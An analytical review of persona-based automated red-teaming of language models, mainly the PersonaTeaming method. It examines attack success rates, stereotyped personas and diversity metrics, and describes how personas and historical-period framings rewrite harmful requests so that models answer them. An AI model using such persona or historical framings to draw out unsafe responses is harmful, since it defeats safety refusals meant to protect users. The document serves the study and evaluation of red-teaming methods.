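Raising w from 0.2 to 0.7 would raise accuracy from 42% to 72%. But if w is already 0.95, a persona could add at most three points. Developers train chatbots to answer carefully, and a graduate-level physics question is already written in experts' language, so w may often be high without a persona. A toddler persona could then lower w much more than an expert persona could raise it, which could explain why Basil and colleagues found harm more easily than benefit. Changing w won't help if neither style contains the right answer.

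This is a simplified picture, since a model doesn't literally choose between two writers, and these studies did not test the explanation directly.

A persona can also change a model's default answer without making it better at the task. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked medical models whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or seek emergency care. Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse made it choose emergency care more often. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on emergency department cases and fell by about 10 on primary care cases.

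A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 100 urgent cases and 100 routine ones.

| | Urgent cases called emergencies | Routine cases called emergencies | Accuracy on urgent cases | Accuracy on routine cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 60 | 20 | 60% | 80% |
| Emergency physician | 80 | 40 | 80% | 60% |

The sensitivity, d′, is about 1.1 in both rows. The persona made the model more likely to call a case an emergency, but no better at telling emergencies from other cases. In a test with only urgent cases, this would look like a gain in medical skill. Abdullahi and colleagues did not calculate d′, so some of the real gain could still reflect better judgement.

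A longer prompt can add knowledge if it contains facts, such as a list of medicines that staff must not crush. *mimeo* (2026) notes that most research has tested short personas with only a name and a role, and proposes compiling the public work of individual experts into material that a model can use. Even this may not help much, as *mimeo* cites a benchmark in which 49 public "skills" (packages of reusable knowledge for AI agents) had almost no effect on about 565 software engineering tasks.

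### Answering questions and thinking of them

Multiple-choice tests measure only part of expertise. They provide the question and the possible answers, whereas the night carer's contribution was thinking to ask about tablets in yoghurt. They also don't measure a red teamer's skill at continuing after a refusal. A model could answer every GPQA question correctly and still write dull attack prompts, so a developer cannot use these results to judge whether an expert persona will write good ones. The depth ratings don't help either, because they also evaluate responses rather than the requests that prompted them.

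When a layperson persona makes a model less accurate, that is a fault in an assistant but may be what a simulated layperson needs. For simulating users, the effects of personas look too small. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that each step up in education, from uneducated to graduate level, added an average of 0.7 points of accuracy, or about 3.5 points over the five steps. On GPQA, PhDs outscore skilled non-experts by 31 points. The comparison is rough because the tests and groups differ, but a persona with little schooling may still write its questions with most of a graduate's knowledge.

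## How do stereotypes show up in generated attack prompts?

In the published examples, a stereotype usually shows up as a role label, some matching vocabulary and a predictable motive, added to a request that almost anyone could have made. Such a prompt can still draw an unsafe response, but the two hand-written personas of ordinary people, which rely most on these additions, did not make attacks more successful on average.

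Almost all of this evidence comes from one method, PersonaTeaming, which adds personas to the RainbowPlus search. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on one target model, GPT-4o. The 2026 study by Deng and colleagues added five more targets.

### How PersonaTeaming rewrites a prompt

With a fixed persona, the method works like this:

1. A developer writes a persona file, a short structured description with fields such as name, age, occupation and habits. It describes either a "red-teaming expert" or a "regular AI user".
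2. The program picks a prompt to rewrite, starting from up to 150 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark.
3. GPT-4o, acting as the mutator, receives the prompt and the persona file. Its instructions are to embody the persona and write one new harmful prompt that fits how this person would think and communicate. RainbowPlus also supplies a risk category and an attack style.
4. The target model responds, and GPT-4o, now acting as the judge, labels the response safe or unsafe.

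The method can also generate personas during the search. GPT-4o writes a new persona for the prompt, then gives both it and the current persona a fitness score from 0 (not suitable for rewriting this prompt) to 1 (perfectly suitable). The method rewrites the prompt with the higher-scoring persona. If the scores tie, it uses the new one, which keeps the search from settling on one persona.

The score depends on the persona's background, its behavioural traits, how well its skills match the prompt, and whether it offers an unusual angle. The judge is not instructed to consider whether the persona is realistic. For a request about illegal drugs, a stereotypical drug dealer will probably score higher than a bus driver, so the selection step may favour the most predictable pairing of person and crime. The score is also only a prediction, because the judge gives it before the mutator writes anything.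 Neither study reports whether high-scoring personas produced more successful prompts.

The instructions for generating ordinary users steer the model towards a particular kind of persona. They require a race, a religion, a political party and a level of wealth, and the religion field offers only "None" or "Religious". They suggest students, parents, workers, retirees and "vulnerable populations", and ask for traits that reflect "personal vulnerabilities". They also say in capital letters that the persona must not be an expert, because models tended to write another red teamer even when asked for an ordinary person. The two examples in the instructions, a mother in Austin and a yoga instructor in Pittsburgh, are personas the researchers wrote by hand for the fixed-persona experiments. Deng and colleagues warn that such examples may influence what the model writes, so the generated users may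 resemble these two.

### The four fixed personas

The two expert files describe people with harmful skills and a reason to use them. Alex Donovan, the political strategist, is good at psychological manipulation and spreading targeted misinformation, and he wants to shape policy. Dr. Ivan Petrov, the "historical revisionist", is a 56-year-old historian in Moscow who grew up under the Soviet system and studies Southeast Asia during the Cold War. He relies on selective evidence and wants to challenge Western dominance in his field. Petrov is something of a stereotype, though his file has little demographic detail beyond his age and city.

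The two user files describe routines instead. Sarah D., the stay-at-home mother, likes meal planning, budgeting and crafts, and belongs to parenting groups on Facebook. She sometimes feels isolated late at night, and she responds warmly to empathy and step-by-step advice. Her occasional part-time remote work doesn't fit the picture of a purely domestic life.

Kimi M., the yoga instructor, is a 27-year-old Japanese woman. Her file lists a background in computer science and psychology, a preference for natural remedies, and a possible distrust of mainstream medicine and technology. Real people combine such traits, and a computer scientist who had lost faith in technology could ask interesting questions. But a model might easily drop the computer science, as the models that Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested tended to drop one of two identities. The published examples include no prompt written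 as Kimi, so they don't show whether this happens.

Neither user file gives the persona a reason to want anything harmful, so the mutator has to invent one when it writes a harmful request in that person's voice.

### A label, a motive and an outsider's voice

One successful prompt written as Sarah concerns keeping a gun at home where the law restricts it. The speaker introduces herself as a concerned stay-at-home mom and gives the safety of her family and neighbourhood as her reason. Deng and colleagues present this as an example of how the persona's identity strengthens the attack.

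Without the label, though, the request could come from almost anyone with a family, and its motive is the one a stranger would guess for a mother. The prompt also makes no use of a more useful fact in the file, Sarah's location. She lives in Texas, where most adults can legally keep a gun at home, and a mother of two small children there would have more reason to ask where to store it. The prompt reflects her social role but none of the knowledge that a person in that role and place would have.

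The strategist persona shows a similar pattern. The seed prompt asks for an argument that women are less intelligent than men. The rewritten prompt keeps this claim, sets it in a political campaign and asks about selective use of research. Without a persona, RainbowPlus had turned the same seed into an unsuccessful request about misusing authoritative sources to make a claim about race. Both prompts involve misusing sources, so the persona mainly added the campaign. A working strategist might have asked which voters such a message would lose. The comparison is also a poor test of the persona because the prompts are about different groups, which could affect the target model's response.

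Models guess motives for other roles too. When a practitioner in the 2026 user study wrote a persona of a product designer, the mutator made the designer resent the time spent on accessibility and ask for a speech against disabled people's needs. Nothing in the role implies this resentment. Some designers may well feel it, but many who work on accessibility chose to do so.

Generated experts can be even less like real people. Two examples, a "copyright violator" and a "media manipulator", have the offence in their titles. They work as attack strategies with a name and an age attached, so it would be odd to judge them by how closely they resemble real people.

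A prompt's voice can sound wrong even when the motive is plausible. People seldom announce their role before asking for help, and the night carer with the tablets had no reason to mention that she was a carer. GPT-4 did something similar when it played a person with impaired vision and brought up the person's sight in response to a question about immigration. The practitioner who said that most rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders made much the same complaint. But this was one person's impression, and that practitioner was the only one of the 11 who never wrote a persona based on themselves, so they had no prompts in their own voice to compare. Nobody counted how many prompts had this problem, or asked mothers and yoga instructors to rate them.

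### The 1920s in a mother's prompts

Deng and colleagues also searched more systematically for stereotyped or distinctive language. For each condition, they treated the successful prompts as one document and the unsuccessful ones as another, then used TF-IDF to find the ten words or word pairs most characteristic of success. The resulting lists support a different conclusion from the one they draw.

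TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a term appears in a document by a weight that is larger for terms found in fewer documents. With only two documents, a common version of the formula gives a weight of 1 to terms that appear in both and 1 + ln(3/2), or about 1.41, to terms that appear in one. A word that appears 50 times in the successful prompts and 300 times in the failures would then score 50 for the successful prompts, while a word that appears 30 times in the successful prompts and never in the failures would score only about 42. The studies do not give their exact formula, but a list made this way would partly show which words are common instead of which ones go with success.

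The table sorts their terms by whether they refer to the past.

| Condition | Terms about the past | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | historical, did historical, historical figure, historical figures, era, prohibition | did, acts, distribute, figure |
| Mother | historical, 1920s, prohibition, prohibition era, depression, great depression | homemade, strategies, secretly, mom discreetly |
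| Generated users | historical, early, roaring | story, narrative, compelling, compelling narrative, craft, craft compelling, convince |
| Generated experts | none that are clear | narrative, tale, spin, charismatic, laws, firearms, transport, outsiders, age, did |

Deng and colleagues cite "homemade", "mom discreetly" and "prohibition era" as signs of the context the mother persona brings. But six of the ten terms listed for her concern the past, mostly the 1920s, Prohibition or the Depression, which have no special connection with a 34-year-old in Austin. Six of the ten terms listed when no persona is used also concern the past, and "prohibition" and "historical" are on both lists.

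Most of the mother's terms can probably be explained more simply by "historical scenarios", one of the ten attack styles that Dang and colleagues defined in RainbowPlus. This style sets a harmful request in an earlier period, and Deng and colleagues recognise it in the terms without a persona. Even "homemade" could belong to a prompt about Prohibition. Only "mom discreetly" clearly comes from the persona, and "mom" is just her label.

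Their interpretation of the generated users has a similar weakness. They suggest that terms such as "story" and "compelling narrative" may reflect the conversational way everyday users write. But "narrative" and "tale" are also on the experts' list, and a request to craft a compelling narrative sounds more like a language model than an everyday user. Neither study compared the terms with prompts that people had written.

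The lists in the two studies are also identical, so they apparently come from the 2025 run on GPT-4o and don't cover the other five models. They compare successful prompts with failed ones within each condition, so they don't measure how common stereotyped language was. If every prompt written as Sarah had contained the word "mom", whether or not it succeeded, the word might not have stood out.

### Which personas made attacks more successful?

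The table gives the attack success rates from the 2026 study.

| Target model | No persona | Mother | Yoga instructor | Political strategist | Historical revisionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
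| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.210 | 0.257 |

Both expert personas beat the baseline on every model, while both user personas fell below it on average. Generated experts also beat the baseline, averaging 0.223, while generated users averaged 0.160, only slightly above it.

The 2025 study reported that every persona added to RainbowPlus raised the success rate, including the two user personas, a mother and a yoga instructor. It tested only GPT-4o, and the 2026 study gives the same figures for that model. Of the five new models, the mother persona beat the baseline on only one, and the yoga instructor persona on none. Deng and colleagues write that user personas are effective on smaller models, but their results suggest the opposite. User personas raised the success rate only on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which the paper classes as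 large.

Even the GPT-4o gain may be luck. The 2025 experiment generated 2,000 prompts per condition, in 200 rounds of ten. If all the prompts were independent, the standard error of the difference between 0.13 and 0.11 would be

√(0.13 × 0.87/2000 + 0.11 × 0.89/2000) ≈ 0.010

which puts the gain just under two standard errors. But the prompts were probably not independent. With a success rate of 0.11, about 69% of rounds should contain at least one success if the ten prompts in a round succeed or fail independently. Only 44% did, which suggests that successes came in clusters. If each round counted as a single trial, the standard error would be about 0.032, and a gain of 0.02 would mean very little. The revisionist's gain of 0.17 would still be more than four standard errors.

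#### A persona or a trick?

Deng and colleagues suggest that the revisionist historian persona worked by moving requests into earlier periods, much as the "historical scenarios" style does. In RainbowPlus, that style should apply to about one prompt in ten, but a historian persona can bring it into all of them. The persona's success therefore does not show that a historian's expertise helps.

Suppose, for illustration, that 28% of prompts with a historical setting succeed against GPT-4o, and 9% of other prompts. A search that uses the setting a tenth of the time will have a success rate of

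0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 9% ≈ 11%

and one that always uses it will reach 28%. These happen to be the real rates without a persona and with the revisionist. The example does not prove that the setting explains the whole gain, since neither study breaks down success by attack style. It does show that a persona could produce a gain of this size by repeating one known trick, with no knowledge of Southeast Asia or anything else.

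The gain also depended heavily on the target model. It was at least 12 points on the OpenAI and Qwen models but only 3 points on the two Gemini models, where the strategist did slightly better.

#### Are the rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues require a clear account of which harmful requests a test is meant to cover. They define an attack as successful if the response is undesirable with respect to the original harmful request. PersonaTeaming's judge instead labels the response to the rewritten prompt, which may ask for something different.

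Personas may change requests in different ways. If the mother's version of a request is milder than the original, a model can properly help with it, and the attack will count as a failure even though the model had no dangerous request to refuse. If the strategist's version is more extreme, an unsafe response may be a worse fault than the original request would have revealed. A ten-point difference between the personas could therefore reflect what they ask for as well as how persuasively they ask.

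The judge is another source of uncertainty. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o wrote the prompts, responded to them and judged its own responses. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may do badly on subjective matters such as bias against marginalised communities, and they did not have people check the judge's labels.

### Do motives drive success and demographic details drive variety?

Deng and colleagues tentatively propose that a persona's stated motives and goals mainly raise the success rate, while its demographic and everyday details mainly make prompts more varied. This is plausible because a goal directs the mutator toward a harmful request, whereas a city or religion only supplies a setting.

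But comparing the expert and user files can't test this, because they differ in too many ways. Besides motives, the experts have professional authority, influential contacts and, in the strategist's case, explicit skills in manipulation and misinformation. Any of these could raise the success rate. The user files give more demographic details, but they also include hobbies and habits and list no harmful skills.

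The instructions also differ for generated personas. The model had to create experts who would be "particularly effective at generating harmful variations" of a prompt, and users who would be effective at generating "interesting" ones. The experts then produced more successful attacks and the users more varied ones, which matches the instructions regardless of the details in the persona files.

Some of the results also fit the proposal poorly:

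- Both fixed experts have a stated motive, yet on GPT-4o the revisionist beat the strategist by 10 points, more than the strategist beat the baseline.
- Kimi's file has her advocating natural remedies, which is a goal of sorts, and she had the lowest average success rate.
- The mother's file is full of demographic details, yet her prompts had a lower average diversity score than the baseline's (0.565 against 0.592), while generated experts scored 0.632.

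A fair test would change one thing at a time. It could start with four versions of Sarah's file, with and without the demographic details and with and without a stated goal, keeping everything else the same. If the success rate were 14% without a goal and 20% with one, regardless of the demographic details, the claim about motives would hold for Sarah. If it reached 20% only in the version with both, the goal's effect would depend on the demographic details, and the two kinds of detail could not be treated separately.

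In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)*, Morasso, Halimi and colleagues (2026) added attack strategies and personas separately to another search method. Strategies mainly raised the success rate, while personas mainly raised the number of working prompts. This partial comparison fits the suspicion that the revisionist succeeded as a strategy.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, show what a controlled design looks like, although they studied opinions, decisions and social judgments instead of attacks. They compared pairs of prompts that differed in one attribute, such as high or low tolerance of risk, and measured how far the model's preference between two answers moved. If a model chooses answer A with a probability of 0.6 under one version and 0.4 under the other, the effect in log odds is

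ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.81

They did this for 57 attributes in seven pairs of small open models, each pair being a model before and after further training. Training strengthened some effects and weakened others. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

Patterns of change from one pair also predicted the effects in another pair poorly. Zhou and colleagues took the pattern from one pair, adjusted only its overall strength, and applied it to another. In 40 of 42 cases, it predicted the new pair's effects less well than a single multiplier for all attributes. So even if a controlled test on GPT-4o showed that motives raise success, a developer would need to repeat it on Gemini before relying on the result there.

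### When a stereotyped prompt finds a real fault

An unsafe response is a fault whoever seems to have asked for it. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to an unconvincing portrayal of a mother, its developer should still fix the problem. One confirmed case is enough to establish the fault.

A stereotype may even be the right test for an attacker who pretends to be a mother to win a chatbot's sympathy. That person will probably rely on an outsider's picture of mothers, much as the mutator does, and might well open with the role and mention the children's safety. A prompt that doesn't sound like Sarah could therefore still resemble what this attacker would write.

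Stereotyped personas might also reveal that a model treats people unequally. Deng and colleagues stress that the reason to state a persona's identity is to detect this unequal treatment, not to find out which groups make good attackers. They sensibly recommend reporting the personas that failed to draw harmful responses as well as those that succeeded. But their method cannot isolate unequal treatment, because it changes both the request and the person asking.

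An older study, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), separated the user's identity from the request more clearly. It used generated personas who introduced themselves in five sentences, and analysed how the identity and the request each affected refusals. Different requests had significantly different effects even within one sensitive category, so if Sarah's request about guns gets a response and Kimi's request about medicines does not, the difference may come entirely from the requests. The study's instructions also asked the model to make each persona's type clear to readers. Obvious cues are reasonable for testing how a model reacts to a stated identity, but they make it hard to know whether it would react the same way to someone who revealed that identity only indirectly.

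A stereotyped prompt is much less useful for finding out what happens to real members of the group. Sarah's average success rate of 0.143 comes from deliberately harmful requests, which most mothers never make, so it cannot be read as a 14% chance that a mother will get an unsafe response. Her failure to beat the baseline also does not show that mothers are safe.

A parent might type "she threw up the tylenol can i give it again" at 2 a.m. The right answer depends on how long ago the child took the medicine and whether any of it stayed down, and a chatbot that always recommended another full dose could cause an overdose. The question itself is harmless and doesn't contain the word "mom". PersonaTeaming starts from harmful requests and prompts the mutator to write another, so it has little chance of finding this question, however many personas it generates.

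## Does a higher diversity score mean a wider range of people?

A higher diversity score doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of people, because the score that red-teaming papers usually report measures how little a set of prompts repeats the same words. Prompts from many kinds of people would probably score well, but so would a single request padded with varied vocabulary. The PersonaTeaming experiments can't distinguish between these two possibilities because they include no prompts from the people the personas describe.

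### How the score works

The diversity score is 1 minus Self-BLEU, which measures how many words the texts in a set share with each other. Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, which researchers devised to compare machine translations with human ones. Deng and colleagues compare prompts in pairs and count single words.

Take three harmless prompts:

- How do I remove wine from a carpet?
- How can I clean wine off a carpet?
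- How do I get wine out of carpet?

Each has eight words. Two of the three possible pairs share five words, and the remaining pair shares four. The average overlap is

(5/8 + 5/8 + 4/8) / 3 ≈ 0.58

so the diversity score is 0.42. Now put "Busy Austin mom here" before one prompt, "Between yoga classes today" before another, and "Before tonight's campaign fundraiser" before the last. The pairs still share five, five and four words, but each prompt now has twelve words. The overlap falls to 0.39 and the score rises to 0.61, although all three people still want wine out of a carpet.

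| Three prompts | Average overlap | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| One request, no persona | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| One request, three personas | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| One request, the Austin mom each time | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| "How do I remove" wine from a carpet, mould from a ceiling, bees from a chimney | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Repeating one persona lowers the score because its four words appear in every prompt. The only set with three different problems scores lowest because its prompts share six of their eight words.

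The score also depends on whether researchers count single words or longer sequences. The prompts without a persona score 0.42 when we count single words and 0.86 when we count pairs of adjacent words. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025), another red-teaming paper, averages over sequences of one to five words, so its scores are not comparable with those of Deng and colleagues.

### Different words or different meanings?

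*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) distinguishes form diversity (how a text says something) from content diversity (what it says). Changing the form alone is fairly easy, but changing the content almost always changes the form too. New kinds of request will therefore usually add some new words, but rewording the same requests also adds them, so new words are weak evidence of new kinds of request.

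*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) used sentences about everyday scenes to test how often diversity measures are wrong. One set had four near-copies of a sentence about a couple walking their dog in the park. A more varied set included a couple who left the dog at home. The near-copies scored 0.593 on the diversity measure 1 minus Self-BLEU, and the more varied set scored 0.486.

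They then took about 5,200 pairs of sets and checked whether each measure ranked the same set as more diverse as GPT-4o had. On a sample of 70 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with trained human raters about 81% of the time. Self-BLEU matched GPT-4o's ratings 48% to 53% of the time, no better than chance. The match rate was 67% to 74% on well-formed sentences but only 28% to 40% on nonsense and scrambled words.

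Most attack prompts are readable, so the results for well-formed sentences are probably the better guide. But misspelling is a standard attack style, and a program that matches exact words counts a misspelt word as a new one.

#### Distances between embeddings

The main alternative is to convert each prompt into an embedding and average the distances between the embeddings. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, these measures were correct 72% to 81% of the time. They also tended to score nonsense higher than sensible sentences.

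Embeddings would probably not solve the carpet problem. A yoga class and a campaign fundraiser differ in meaning as well as wording, so adding them would move the prompts' embeddings apart even though the request stayed the same. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) makes a related objection, that spreading out the embeddings of attack prompts does not necessarily produce varied attack styles or risk categories.

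Deng and colleagues also use embeddings, but they measure the variety of changes to prompts instead of the variety of the prompts themselves. For each successful prompt, they take its embedding and subtract that of either the most similar failed prompt or the seed prompt. They then average the distances between the resulting vectors.

The version based on seeds can be misleading. Suppose the mutator turns two different seeds, with embeddings s₁ and s₂, into the same prompt x. The distance between the two changes is

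|(x − s₁) − (x − s₂)| = |s₂ − s₁|

which is as large as the distance between the seeds, even though the final prompts are identical. If the mutator left both seeds untouched, the distance would be zero, even though the prompts would differ.

### What PersonaTeaming's scores show

The table gives diversity scores for the 2026 study's six target models. The last column shows each average, recalculated from the study's scores for the individual models.

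| Condition | Published average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.592 | 0.595 |
| Political strategist | 0.553 | 0.498 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.580 | 0.543 |
| Mother | 0.565 | 0.532 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.633 | 0.607 |
| Generated experts | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| Generated users | 0.670 | 0.670 |

If the individual scores are right, the published averages for all four fixed personas are too high. Correcting the averages does not move any persona across the baseline, but it leaves the yoga instructor only just above it.

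Deng and colleagues give the same explanation for the fixed experts' low scores as for the repeated Austin mom: every prompt shares elements of one persona. This can't be the whole explanation, because the yoga instructor is also a single persona but beat the baseline. Her file combines computer science, psychology and natural remedies, which may give the mutator more subjects to draw on, but nobody has tested this.

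Generated users beat the baseline on all six models. The gain was 0.18 on GPT-4o mini but only 0.02 or 0.03 on three of the others. Their averages on the two embedding measures were also the highest of any condition, about 6% and 4% above the baseline. So the generated users probably made the prompts more varied in some way, but we can't tell from these measures whether the prompts raised different concerns or the same concerns with different background details.

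The diversity score barely changed with the number of personas. In the 2025 experiment on GPT-4o, prompts scored 0.61 with no persona, 0.60 with the mother alone, and 0.62 with 200 distinct generated experts. These scores are too close to show which set used 200 personas. Deng and colleagues also say they did not design the method to realistically reproduce how human red teamers with these backgrounds would attack a model.

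### When the prompts became nearly identical

Deng and colleagues also ran the persona generator without RainbowPlus's grid of risk categories and attack styles. On GPT-4o, the prompts from generated users still scored 0.66 for diversity. On Qwen2.5-72B, the score fell to 0.10, so an average pair of prompts shared about 90% of its words. Both embedding distances were also much lower than the baseline's, at 0.38 and 0.84 compared with 0.93 and 1.68.

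They conclude that the grid is essential for stopping the prompts from converging on wording close to the seeds. The distances suggest that most of the successful prompts may have come from a few similar seeds, perhaps because the search kept rewriting one early success. If many different seeds had all turned into one prompt, the distance based on seeds should have stayed large, but it fell. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation.

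The attack success rate did not show how similar the prompts were. It was 0.21, about twice the baseline's 0.10, and 76% of rounds contained at least one success, compared with 47% for the baseline. If this run had 2,000 prompts, as in the 2025 experiment, it produced about 420 unsafe responses, but prompts so similar may have exposed only a few distinct faults. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which studies attackers trained by reinforcement learning rather than personas, argues for tracking the diversity of attacks alongside their success rate.

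#### A second collapse or a misprint?

The 2026 study also lists a diversity score of 0.09 for users generated without the grid on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but does not discuss it. The score is probably wrong, because it would make the average for this condition 0.443, and the published average is 0.535. That average requires a score of 0.64 on Flash.

Other results for the two Gemini models also look suspicious. On Flash, the success rate, the share of successful rounds and one of the embedding distances match to two decimal places with and without the grid. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, those three figures and the diversity score all match. Separate runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so someone may have copied figures from one condition to the other.

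That leaves one clear collapse, on Qwen2.5-72B. There is also some evidence from the generated experts that the grid helps. Without the grid, their diversity scores fell from 0.61 to 0.35 on Qwen2.5-72B, from 0.65 to 0.48 on Flash, and from 0.61 to 0.45 on Pro.

### How choosing the best persona could narrow a set

The grid spreads the search across risks and attack styles, but not across people. PersonaTeaming's fitness score may even narrow the range of people by favouring predictable pairings of persona and request, such as a drug dealer with a request about drugs.

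Imagine that the current persona and the new one each have a 30% chance of being the type of person most readers would expect for a request. If the scorer always prefers the expected type, the chance that the winner is of that type is

1 − 0.7² = 51%

The scorer's instructions do mention unusual angles, and this could reduce the effect.

A diversity score could easily miss this kind of narrowing. Ten kinds of harm and ten kinds of people make 100 possible pairings. A set of prompts that always pairs a harm with the expected kind of person covers only ten of them, but it may still score very well because dealers, hackers and crooked accountants use such different vocabularies. The set would contain no accountant asking about drugs, and no retired teacher at all unless one of the ten harms happened to suit retired teachers.

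If the generated users also resemble Sarah and Kimi, the two examples in the generator's instructions, the set may contain many women around 30 with wholesome hobbies. Their different names, cities and hobbies would still add new words to the prompts.

All of this is inference, because neither PersonaTeaming study compared runs with and without the scorer, or with different examples. A fair test would choose personas at random in some runs, keep everything else the same, and count how many pairings of person and harm each method reached.

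### Personas in simulated online abuse

In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) used random selection to generate harmful comments for testing programs that detect online abuse. GPT-4o wrote 3,000 user profiles, each based partly on a few forums drawn from a list of 30,472. The researchers randomly paired each profile with a harmful strategy, such as shocking people or derailing the discussion, and had three models reply to real Reddit threads in that role. For comparison, the models also replied to threads without a persona.

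Diversity was measured in four ways: Self-BLEU, vocabulary size, the ratio of distinct words to total words, and how evenly the comments were spread across types of harm. Applying these measures to three models and two sets of harmful strategies gave 24 comparisons in English. Personas increased diversity in 22 of them. The exceptions were GPT-4o's ratios of distinct to total words, which fell with both sets of strategies.

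Some of the gains are hard to interpret. In one comparison, GPT-4o's vocabulary grew from 152 words without personas to 2,152 with them, but Lee and colleagues describe the first version as prone to refusals, and repeated refusals use few different words. The refusals also explain that version's high ratio of distinct words.

The larger problem is that the personas included instructions on how to be harmful. A model with a persona received a strategy's name and description along with sample comments, while a model without one received only the thread and a request for a harmful comment. With the trolling strategies, GPT-4o's entropy across ten types of trolling rose from 2.485 to 2.766 bits, or from the equivalent of about 5.6 equally common types to 6.8. Assigning six different trolling strategies would probably raise the entropy even if every profile were the same.

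Lee and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with only the profile and with only the strategy. Each spread the comments out more in a plot of their embeddings, but the paper gives diversity scores only for the full persona and for the version without a persona. We therefore can't tell how much of the measured gain came from the invented profiles.

Two of the few published profiles describe graphic designers in their late twenties, one in Toronto and one in Portland. Another describes a yacht captain. His randomly chosen forums include one about anorexia, but the published extract from his biography covers only sailing, naval history and games. The model may have left out the detail that didn't fit.

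A persona can also add a stereotyped detail to a comment without adding a perspective. In a thread about Korean pop stars' usernames, a comment written with the persona of a military history enthusiast compared them with the names used by North Korean hackers. The comparison makes the comment different from those around it, but it seems to reflect the word "military" in the persona more than a historian's knowledge.

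#### How human comments compared

Lee and colleagues compared their generated comments with eight existing datasets. The average distance between the comments' embeddings was 0.920, close to the 0.923 and 0.932 of two trolling datasets and higher than in the other six. From this, they conclude that the comments are about as diverse as human-curated data.

However, two sets can be equally spread out and have almost nothing in common. The generated comments also replied to threads on many subjects, while one of the human datasets was about Covid-related hate, so the topics alone could account for some of the difference. Five people rated 100 comments for harmfulness, but not for whether they sounded like anyone in particular.

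### What would show that the added variety is real?

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two collections of persona-based prompts with two collections written by people. The prompts were ordinary chatbot instructions, not attacks. The persona-based prompts were less diverse on all five measures. One measure was how much a compression program could shrink the prompts, since repetitive text shrinks more. Differences in prompt length may explain part of the gap.

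They also had models respond to creative writing prompts with a detailed persona, a short label such as "a PR manager", or no persona. The table shows the responses' scores for variety in word sequences, where higher means more varied.

| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.87 | 3.15 |
| Short label | 2.85 | 3.23 |
| Detailed persona | 2.84 | 3.26 |
| No persona, with a length limit | 3.08 | 3.32 |

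Asking for a shorter response raised the diversity score more than any persona did. Personas made the wording of DeepSeek's responses slightly more varied, but the responses scored 0.58 with or without personas on a measure meant to capture similarity of meaning. Kambhatla and colleagues leave rigorous measurement of meaning to future work.

For the night carer, a better test would start by asking real carers what they would type to a chatbot. Researchers would then generate the same number of questions, of similar length, with and without personas. Readers who didn't know where each question came from would sort all the questions, real and generated, by content.

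Suppose that the carers' questions fall into 40 kinds, and the generated ones turn out like this:

| | Kinds of question | Kinds that carers also asked | Share of carers' 40 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 15 | 10 | 25% |
| Personas | 30 | 12 | 30% |

Using personas doubled the variety of questions but covered only two more of the carers' concerns. The other 18 kinds of question might be real ones that this group happened not to ask, or they might be questions that carers don't ask. Collecting questions from a second group of carers would help to tell which, and would also show how much of one group's range another group normally covers.

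To support a claim about a wider range of people, the researchers would have to compare the personas' questions with those of real people from several groups. The carer personas' questions should match those of real carers better than those of real yoga instructors, and the reverse should be true for the yoga instructor personas. If both sets of questions matched both groups equally well, the personas would have added variety without representing either group.

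Harmful comments are harder to collect on request, but Lee and colleagues took their threads from a public Reddit archive. Researchers could compare the generated replies with hostile replies that real users left on the same threads, which would keep the topic constant.

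## How can a persona set be checked before it is used?

A developer can check a persona set in five steps, starting with the easiest: list who is in it, look for traits that always appear together, measure how widely the personas differ, change one label at a time, and have members of the groups judge the resulting text. Each step can miss faults that another would reveal. Searching for marked words or caricature also helps, but it covers only the personas already in the set.

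### Who is in the set, and who is missing

Checking who is missing from a persona set requires first deciding whom the system serves. The users of a care-home chatbot might include night carers, agency staff, nurses, managers and residents' relatives. A set of 50 carers of varied ages and religions would still leave out most of these groups.

Many researchers don't check their personas before using them. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas with language models, and only 22 discussed whether their personas were representative. Of the 63 studies, 27 targeted an undifferentiated "general population", five an occupational group and three a healthcare population. Gender appeared in 25 studies and age in 19, but disability in only five and veteran status in one. The review offers a checklist that starts with the task, the target population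 and the source of the personas.

Counting how many personas share an attribute can reveal large imbalances. Amin and colleagues' review of 81 articles cites a study in which 72% of generated technology professionals came from elite universities, compared with 9% in LinkedIn data. In another, 86% of personas created for addiction research lived in the United States, although the prompts specified no location.

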